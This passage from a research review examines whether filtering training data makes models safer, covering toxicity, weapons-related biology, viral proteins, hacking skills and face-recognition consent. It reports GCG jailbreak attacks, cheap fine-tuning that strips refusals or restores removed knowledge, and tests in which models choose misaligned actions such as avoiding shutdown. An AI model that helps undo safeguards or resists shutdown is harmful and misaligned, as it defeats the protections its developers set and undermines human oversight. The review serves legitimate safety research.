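√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

which is 0.43 for these networks. The team made the sequences from one process rare, varied how rare they were, and trained ten networks on each dataset. Entanglement for the common features averaged about 0.8. For the rare ones it started higher and fell towards that level as the network saw more of them.

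Toxicity in a heavily filtered dataset would be like one of those rare features. The analogy is loose, since nobody knows how many features a real language model represents. A model also has limited space for representing features, so giving one a clearer direction may push others closer together.

### Adding text from 4chan

The team then tested the idea on Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained six versions on the same amount of text from C4, with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive content, making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. Keeping the amount of C4 fixed avoided the shrinking datasets of the earlier experiment, but models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. The team didn't train any version with the same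 amount of extra text from a harmless forum, so the experiment can't separate the effect of abuse from that of informal conversation in general.

Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data grew, while general knowledge hardly changed. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Both scores are low, since guessing would get about 25%.

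The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activity of a single attention head, one of 384 small components in each model that pass information between words. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none. The model with 4chan text also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more than the average because safeguards act on the best heads.

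The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt that asked for respectful and unbiased output. Another was steering, which changes the activity of the 30 most informative heads as the model writes, to push it away from the toxic direction. They also tried fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the one people prefer. They scored the output on two sets of prompts: Toxigen, which concerns 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts, which contains sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

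The table compares the model trained only on C4 ("clean") with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so it shows how much a safeguard harms the model's general performance.

| Safeguard | Toxigen: clean / 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean / 10% | Loss: clean / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
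| Prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without a safeguard, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the safeguards, it was less toxic than the clean model under the same treatment. But the same setting can damage the two models by different amounts. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score to 2.63 but raised its loss to 3.23. Its perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices at each step, rose from about 14 to about 25, a severe loss of fluency.

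A fairer comparison matches models by loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan model scored 16.25 with weak steering, at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed strong steering to reach 19.82, at a loss of 2.88. The 4chan model was therefore both less toxic and less damaged, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. On Real Toxicity Prompts, its advantage is smaller and depends on the setting. The 4chan model scored 20.09 with weak steering, at a loss of 2.65, and the clean model scored almost the same, 20.41, with medium steering, at a loss of 2.72. At losses near 2.87, the clean model scored 13.33 and the 4chan model 14.28, so the advantage had disappeared.

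### What happened after ordinary post-training

Steering is mostly a research tool, whereas fine-tuning and preference training are standard parts of post-training. After fine-tuning, the 4chan model was slightly less toxic than the clean one, scoring 37.62 on Toxigen against 39.27, though its loss was slightly higher. The fine-tuning data covered general instructions, mathematics and code. It hardly reduced the clean model's toxicity, but it lowered the 4chan model's score by 12 points, enough to remove the extra toxicity that the forum had added.

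Preference training made a bigger difference. The 4chan model scored 27.45 on Toxigen and 13.02 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the other model scored 38.86 and 29.67. Their losses were almost equal. This is probably the most important result for developers, since it didn't depend on an unusual method or a badly damaged model.

Adding toxic data helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, but stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the Toxigen score was about the same at 15% as at 10%, then rose to 29.34 at 20%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. Even 10% is far more than ordinary web text contains, and the best share for a much larger model trained on far more data could be very different.

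The team also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model answer harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% (92 requests) with the clean model and 38.5% (77 requests) with the 4chan model. There were only 200 requests, and if the two sets of results were independent samples, a rough 95% range for the difference under strong steering would run from about 2 points in the clean model's favour to 17 points in the 4chan model's. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model much more than the clean one, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to give a usable harmful answer for that reason alone.

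The benefit also disappears if someone turns the safeguard off. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the steering or the prompt. Without them, the 4chan model was 8 points more toxic on Toxigen and 15 points more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control over whether the safeguards stay on, so the same training data could make its product safer while making a model with published weights more dangerous.

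### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree that post-training hides harmful abilities without removing them, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that developers should build safety into pretraining. Their method includes filtering, yet their experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that filtering alone can backfire.

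The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages and other text. Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team kept the higher score. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm they described. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The worst documents, which scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The team also turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.

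After pretraining, every model received the same safety training. Almost none of them complied with harmful requests after that, whatever their pretraining data. Differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems. Customers routinely use this kind of extra training to adapt a model for their own purposes, and it often weakens the model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning.

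| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Everything, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full recipe, including warning marks in harmful passages | 8.4% |

In the full recipe, the team inserted a special marker throughout harmful passages during pretraining. A program can later check how likely the model is to produce the marker next and discard continuations that seem to be heading towards harmful text. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning worked much less well, and attacks succeeded about 30% of the time.

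Filtering alone therefore made the model five points more vulnerable and accounts for none of the improvement. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately or give a margin of error for the five points. Filtering barely changed average accuracy on nine standard tests, which was 42.8% with all the text and 42.7% with only the safest text, whereas question answering got worse in the 2023 experiment.

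Most of the gain came from the rewritten documents that the team substituted for the harmful ones. These kept much of the information but changed the lesson a model could draw from it. A developer may therefore be able to keep slurs and threats out of the training set without leaving the model ignorant of what they are. Rewriting doesn't answer every ethical objection, though, because a person who never agreed to the use of her words might also object to a paraphrase.

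The team didn't add the refusals and moral lessons to the unfiltered text, so the results can't show whether filtering adds any benefit once those examples are included.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made that comparison for text about AI systems that deceive or harm people. Web pages contain a lot of it, from science fiction to safety research, and a model trained on them might learn that this is how an AI assistant behaves. The text isn't necessarily offensive, but as with insults, the reason for removing it is that developers fear the model will imitate it.

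The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, several times larger than those in the other experiments but far smaller than leading commercial ones. They used a list of terms to flag about 9% of the pretraining text, including many neutral articles about AI. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of the remaining ones to keep the dataset the same size. In other versions, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems had a tempting chance to misbehave but chose to behave well.

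They tested the models with questions that offered two actions. One was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown, meaning it went against what the developers intend. The rates below are for the main set of 2,671 questions, and the post-training results are for models given no extra instruction about their role.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
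| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training and by 4 points afterwards. When the researchers told the post-trained models that they were AI assistants, filtering lowered the rate by more than 4 points, from 41.0% to 31.4%. But the good examples helped far more, and filtering added little to them. Among post-trained models that had been trained on the good examples, the filtered one did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in the basic test and slightly better when told it was an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small benefit doesn't justify the trouble of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text.

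This seems to conflict with *Safety Pretraining*, where filtering alone made matters worse, but the tests measure different things. When asked what an AI assistant would do, a model can repeat behaviour it has read about, so removing bad examples should help. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise the harm, and it may need to have seen something similar to do so. The difference could also come from the size of the datasets or the fine-tuning on mathematics, and no one has run both tests on the same models.

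Another of the 2026 results partly supports the case for keeping bad examples. When the team added documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices first rose to 50.8%, but after post-training it was 26.9%, lower than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier to correct, as in the 4chan experiment. When they added the documents only in the last tenth of training or later, however, the rate after post-training was about 45%, well above the unfiltered model's. They trained each version only once, because each run cost about $35,000.

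Good examples did not protect the models against deliberate misuse. Further training on harmless data left their behaviour roughly unchanged, but fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice led all four main versions to give broadly harmful answers, whether or not the researchers had filtered their pretraining data. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filters that keep knowledge of particular technical subjects out of a model, such as the methods developers use to monitor its reasoning.

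## Experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

The best evidence that excluding data can make a model safer comes from filters that target technical knowledge. Most of this evidence concerns biology that could help someone make a weapon. Refusals offer little protection once a company has published a model's weights, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing and the company can't recall the copies.

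### Removing biology from a language model

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter used only the list of suspicious terms. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5% of documents there. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total.

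The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. Anyone who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on it, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which a model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and on the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but still showed some knowledge. Filtering hardly changed their scores for common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

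The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the main alternative safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. The same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The refusals in *Safety Pretraining* were less resistant to harmless fine-tuning.

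Casper overstated the result when he said, in a University of Oxford announcement (2025), that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His team acknowledges in its paper that 10,000 steps is not very much, and other researchers later estimated that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. Finding the right text is harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. If they are right, the filter mainly stops people who can't collect the text it removed.

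*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises another doubt, which is that slow retraining is weak evidence that knowledge is missing. If a filter catches every harmful document, the finished weights carry no information about those documents, but the model may still have learned something relevant from safe text. The speed of retraining also depends on how the weights are arranged. A quick rearrangement that changed none of the model's answers made an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model slower to retrain than a filtered one. This objection doesn't affect the low scores from before the retraining.

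Filtering also fails if a user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text. The team points out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds less.

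They also tried teaching the models false biology, which didn't improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The rewritten documents in *Safety Pretraining* had worked better, but they weren't meant to mislead the model about facts.

All these results come from fairly weak models that were not trained as chatbots. The unfiltered model answered only about half the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Knowing facts is also very different from being able to help someone build a weapon. The team warns that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

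### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, with and without the material a classifier had flagged. Filtering lowered accuracy on four-option questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%.

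Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it measures scores from the 25% that guessing would earn. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8, a drop of less than three points. The experiment shows that a filter can work on several kinds of weapon at once. But because neither model knew much, it provides little evidence of how much filtering would reduce the knowledge of a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

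At the threshold the team chose, filtering caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. For one filter, the team used a large language model to check the small classifier's decisions, because it had been the best at spotting harmful text among artificial documents. But the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues left the question of retraining to later work.

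### Removing words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. If an article about hydroponic gardening contains one sentence about food poisoning, a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the small models they could train know too little about weapons for a loss of that knowledge to be measurable. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

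A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. One version of the method left these tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder, which hid the medical content completely but left gaps in the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens removed less of the models' biology knowledge than filtering whole documents.

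Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured what they call a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with placeholders and about 30-fold with document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that an unfiltered model would have reached the same poor level of medical knowledge with one 7,000th of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

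Restoring the knowledge takes less than 7,000 times the effort, because an attacker starts with a model that already knows English and biology. The researchers compared filtering with unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to erase knowledge. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the largest model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as the one that had undergone unlearning. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than document filtering had in *Deep Ignorance*. The benefit of filtering evidently depends a lot on the subject, the filter and the safeguard it is compared with.

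*DETER* combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. For a one-billion-parameter model, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn. Because the method uses the unwanted text during training, it can't satisfy someone who objects to that text being used without their consent.

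Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects. The models still answered common health questions, but some answers were gibberish and others were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Wrong answers could hurt someone who asks an innocent question about a related subject, though they are harmless, even welcome, when the user wants to make a weapon.

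### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model with a gap in its knowledge would be safer if it declined to answer questions that fall in the gap. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more everyday ones. The document-filtered model refused everyday questions almost as often as health questions.

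The success of token filtering is surprising, given that models trained on less abuse are worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford think medical content is easier to recognise because the filtered model has hardly ever learned from medical terms, so it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A toxic message consists mostly of familiar words, and its toxicity depends on how the writer uses them.

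They checked this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A developer could therefore teach such a model to avoid a whole subject, such as virology, but not to tell dangerous questions within it from harmless ones, so the model would refuse doctors as well as attackers.

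### Viral proteins

Doctors and vaccine researchers have more at stake in specialised biological models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids. It can then estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, studied the effect of leaving viral proteins out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without those proteins.

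Filtering out viral proteins mainly hurt predictions about viruses. For the largest models, the team compared the predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. Filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement about which mutations matter most, and hardly changed it for other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

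However, the loss did not correspond to how dangerous the viruses were. Much of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, which the unfiltered models predicted best. Predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so its effect on predictions for a virus may have little to do with how dangerous biosecurity experts consider that virus.

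Fine-tuning on viral proteins then reversed almost all of the loss. At the prices the team assumed, the computing would cost about $1 for a model of 150 million parameters, $15 for one of 650 million and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The cost could become an obstacle for much bigger models. These estimates exclude the work of finding the sequences, though most of the sequences are public. The team trained each model only once and stopped earlier than the developers of ESM-2, the model family the team copied. The team suspects that longer training would have made filtering more effective.

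### What defenders lose

Developers of biological models already filter their data this way. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with published weights, excluded a large set of viral proteins from its training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite the developers' finding that the filter substantially weakened the model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

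Vaccine researchers need those predictions to learn which mutations a virus can survive, because those are the ones that might let it escape a vaccine. A filter meant to stop somebody from making a virus more dangerous therefore also takes a tool away from people preparing for its natural evolution. An average over all proteins would hide most of this loss in accuracy. The evidence consists of prediction scores, so it doesn't show that any vaccine arrived later or worked less well.

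Cheap retraining reduces both the harm and the benefit of filtering. If an attacker can restore the ability for $80, so can a virology laboratory with the necessary skills. Filtering would help defenders on balance only if they could get the missing data or an unfiltered model more easily than attackers could.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. The proposal relies on their finding that a filtered model can still use such knowledge when given abstracts that contain it. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for approved users. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without restarting training. Maiwald and colleagues see promise in controlling access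 to the data, because their models did not readily learn about one viral family from data on others.

A filter may also remove less than its developers hope. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Scale, a company that supplies AI training data, and several research partners report that harmful knowledge may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody can say how much protection the filter gave, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without it.

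### Hacking skills in a released model

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied a similar idea to cyberattacks before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks on which it rewarded the model for success, but kept the model's general coding skills.

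Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker could also use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The cuts fit Moonshot's stated aim, which was only to avoid releasing weights that pushed hacking ability beyond the existing limit.

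This did not test removing knowledge from the start. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model is built on K3's base and differs mainly in its post-training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks during pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot chose to preserve. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model was still highly capable, attacking three simulated computer networks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026.

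The reported figures don't measure how much the cuts hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but that test doesn't measure security work separately. Defenders often have to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw before anyone will repair it, so losing some of that skill may well hurt them. Moonshot could find out by giving both versions of its model the same flaws to find and fix.

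### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on biology than on toxic text because knowledge differs from dispositions, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests. A disposition requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from scattered examples and ordinary language. Technical facts are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

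Several findings support this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out text about misbehaving AI had a much smaller effect after post-training. In the protein models, by contrast, leaving out some viral families mainly damaged predictions for those families, which suggests the models needed that specific data.

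Other findings fit less well. Filtering halved toxic output in the 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, so it can change a disposition, at least until later training changes it again. Knowledge can also return, and restoring it in the protein models cost less than $80. Knowledge and dispositions may differ mainly in how much further training it takes to bring them back and how hard the necessary text is to obtain, since far fewer people can write a virology dataset than a set of rude replies.

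Many abilities also combine the two. For example, a moderation tool has to know coded slurs to recognise abuse. Even within medicine, whether a model learned to refuse the right questions depended on how Rathi and Radford filtered the data. So far, studies of toxicity and studies of technical knowledge have used different model sizes, filters and attacks, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. A fair test would remove biology from one copy of a model and abuse from another, then put the same effort into restoring each.

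## Experiments that change which images a model is trained on

A face recognition model is trained on many pictures of each of several thousand people. It learns to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. In use, it mostly compares people who were not in its training set. If what it learned transfers poorly from one racial group to another, it should make more errors on people from groups that are scarce in the training set, and training on equal numbers from every group should solve the problem. Several teams have tried this, with disappointing results.

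### Equal numbers from every group

Much of this research uses BUPT-Balancedface, a set of 1.3 million pictures of 28,000 celebrities. Its creators sorted people into four rough categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), with 7,000 people in each. *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition* (2021) also used a related training set whose racial mix roughly matches the world's population instead of being equal. Researchers often test the resulting models on Racial Faces in the Wild, which contains 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category. The model has to decide whether both photographs in a pair show the same person.

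*Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) found that models trained on the balanced set still recognised white faces best. The researchers then kept the other 21,000 people in the training set and cut the number of white people, in one case to zero. Even the model trained without white people was more accurate on white faces than on Black ones, so scarcity in the training set can't explain that gap. The researchers asked whether the photographs themselves favour the white group, which could happen if that group's pictures are sharper or its pairs of pictures easier to judge.

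The team also concluded that pictures of white people help a model recognise everyone. But removing all of these pictures shrinks the training set by a quarter, so some of the benefit could come from having more pictures of people, whatever their race. The toxicity experiments by Longpre and colleagues had the same weakness.

*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) compared 89 training sets drawn from BUPT-Balancedface. Each had 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person, and only the racial mix changed. An even split did not give the most equal accuracy across groups. A set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three categories had the same average accuracy as an even split, about 75%, with smaller differences between groups. Average accuracy was highest with a set that was 75% African and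 25% Caucasian, while the differences between groups were smallest with one that was 25% African and 75% Asian.

They measured unfairness as the variance of the four groups' accuracies:

variance = the average of (group's accuracy − mean accuracy)² over the four groups

The mix with the lowest variance in accuracy across groups is not necessarily the safest one. Suppose one model scores 80%, 76%, 74% and 70% on the four groups. Its mean is 75% and its variance is 13. A second model that scores 70% on every group has a variance of zero, yet it is worse for three groups and better for none. Even when accuracy is equal across groups, one group can have a higher rate of false matches.

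The best of 89 mixtures on a single test will also have scored well partly by luck, and these models were weak, given that random guessing would get half the pairs right. The result undermines the assumption that equal numbers are the natural fair choice, but it doesn't show that a developer can safely leave a group out. When Gwilliam and colleagues trained models on one category at a time, accuracy depended far more on the category than on which of four training methods they used.

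The study also found that adding more pictures of people already in a dataset, instead of adding new people, could improve accuracy for all four categories. This could help developers who want consent from the people pictured, because a company with a few thousand volunteers might gain a lot by taking more pictures of each one.

Training on equal numbers of men and women has not closed the accuracy gap between the sexes either. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of images of each. Gwilliam and colleagues cite work in which the accuracy gap persisted after this kind of balancing. In 2026, researchers were still starting from the racially balanced set and adding a further correction, as in *Bias Mitigation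 in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). This evidence fits the finding of Alloula and colleagues that a group's share of the training data poorly predicts how well a model will perform on that group.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of one million annotated photographs meant to make face recognition fairer. Earlier audits had found that commercial face analysis did poorly on darker-skinned women. Two months later, NBC News reported that IBM had taken the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without notifying their owners. The people pictured had not agreed to this use. The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) quotes the head of Creative Commons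 as saying that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

Dulhanty and Wong listed seven prominent face recognition training sets released between 2014 and 2018, the largest with pictures of 672,057 people, and found that none of the creators had obtained informed consent. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints*, traced such images to university campuses, CCTV feeds, social media, celebrity databases and search engines.

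An earlier investigation by Harvey and Jules LaPlace led to the withdrawal of several datasets in June 2019. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, which held 10 million pictures of about 100,000 people, though it told the *Financial Times* it did so because the research challenge was over. Stanford and Duke universities removed sets of camera footage from their websites.

Copies survived, as did datasets that other people had derived from them. Dulhanty and Wong used a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M that a group at Imperial College London was distributing. Seven years after the withdrawal, *How Private is Private?* (2026) used another derivative to evaluate methods of hiding people's identities. It also used WebFace42M, Glint360K and MegaFace, and acknowledges that the original collectors had no individual consent for any of the four datasets. Researchers were still testing models on the Duke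 footage in January 2026, although *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) cites the footage's withdrawal as evidence that privacy rules have made data hard to collect.

These withdrawals are weak evidence of what face recognition would lose without scraped faces, because researchers could still get the old data and the newer collections came from the same kind of source.

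### Recognising people from the training set

Excluding people's photographs from training data can also protect them. Dulhanty and Wong tested whether a face recognition system finds people more easily if it was trained on their photographs. They used a version of ArcFace, a leading open-source method, trained on 5.2 million pictures from MS-Celeb-1M. From another celebrity collection, they chose 1,000 people whose names were on the training list and 1,000 whose names were not. Each group was half men and half women, and they used 50 pictures of each person.

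They hid one picture of a person among about a million pictures of other people and searched for it using each of that person's other 49 pictures. They did this for every picture, for a total of 2.45 million searches per group. The table shows how often the hidden picture was the first result.

| People searched for | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 79.71% | 78.50% | 80.93% |
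| Not in the training set | 75.73% | 77.30% | 74.17% |
| Difference in points | 3.98 | 1.20 | 6.76 |

The system correctly identified people about four percentage points more often when they were in its training set. A protester who fears police surveillance would therefore want to be left out, while the family of a missing person might wish the system had been trained on more pictures of her. Dulhanty and Wong see the result mainly as a threat to privacy, because people who never consented became easier to identify. They also warn that more accurate systems may harm African Americans and Hispanics most, because they are overrepresented in American mugshot databases.

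The effect was more than five times as large for women as for men. Women were harder to find than men when they were outside the training set, but slightly easier when they were in it. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the training set may have contained too few women for the model to generalize as well to unfamiliar female faces. That would match the learning-curve prediction that the scarcer group loses more from exclusion.

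The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody trained a copy of the model without the first 1,000 people. Those people may have been more famous than the others and had better photographs. Some of the test pictures may also have been in the training set. *What is a Goldilocks Face Verification Test Set?* (2024) found that popular training and test sets for faces generally share people, and sometimes the same images, which makes models look more accurate than they are. Every search in the audit also included a correct picture, so the audit did not measure the risk of falsely matching an innocent person when police search for somebody who isn't in their database.

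### Surveillance footage and tracking

A Pranav and Anne Lauscher make the most sweeping claim that models don't need to be trained on images of people who didn't consent. AAAI (2026), an association of AI researchers, published their paper, *Training on Mass Surveillance Datasets Provides No Empirical Benefits*, in the proceedings of its October conference on AI and ethics. The paper is about person re-identification, which means matching pictures of the same person from different cameras. Re-identification usually relies on the whole body, so the results don't directly apply to face recognition.

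Many re-identification datasets consist of footage of pedestrians, students and shoppers recorded without their consent. Researchers defend these datasets as useful for building surveillance systems. *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets* (Wrobel, 2026) presents a test of that defence. Pranav and Lauscher trained models with eight architectures on this footage and used them to track pedestrians on three benchmarks. The models did no better than a general encoder, an all-purpose image network not specially trained on this footage. Pooling five re-identification datasets into one made no difference.

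The special training also taught the models to use clothing colour as a shortcut for identifying people. Colour was much easier to read from their internal numbers than identity was, and different people in the same colour produced three to five times as many false matches. A tracker built this way could switch from a suspect in a red coat to a stranger in another red coat. Pranav and Lauscher conclude that nobody should build such datasets, since they offer no benefit to weigh against the lack of consent.

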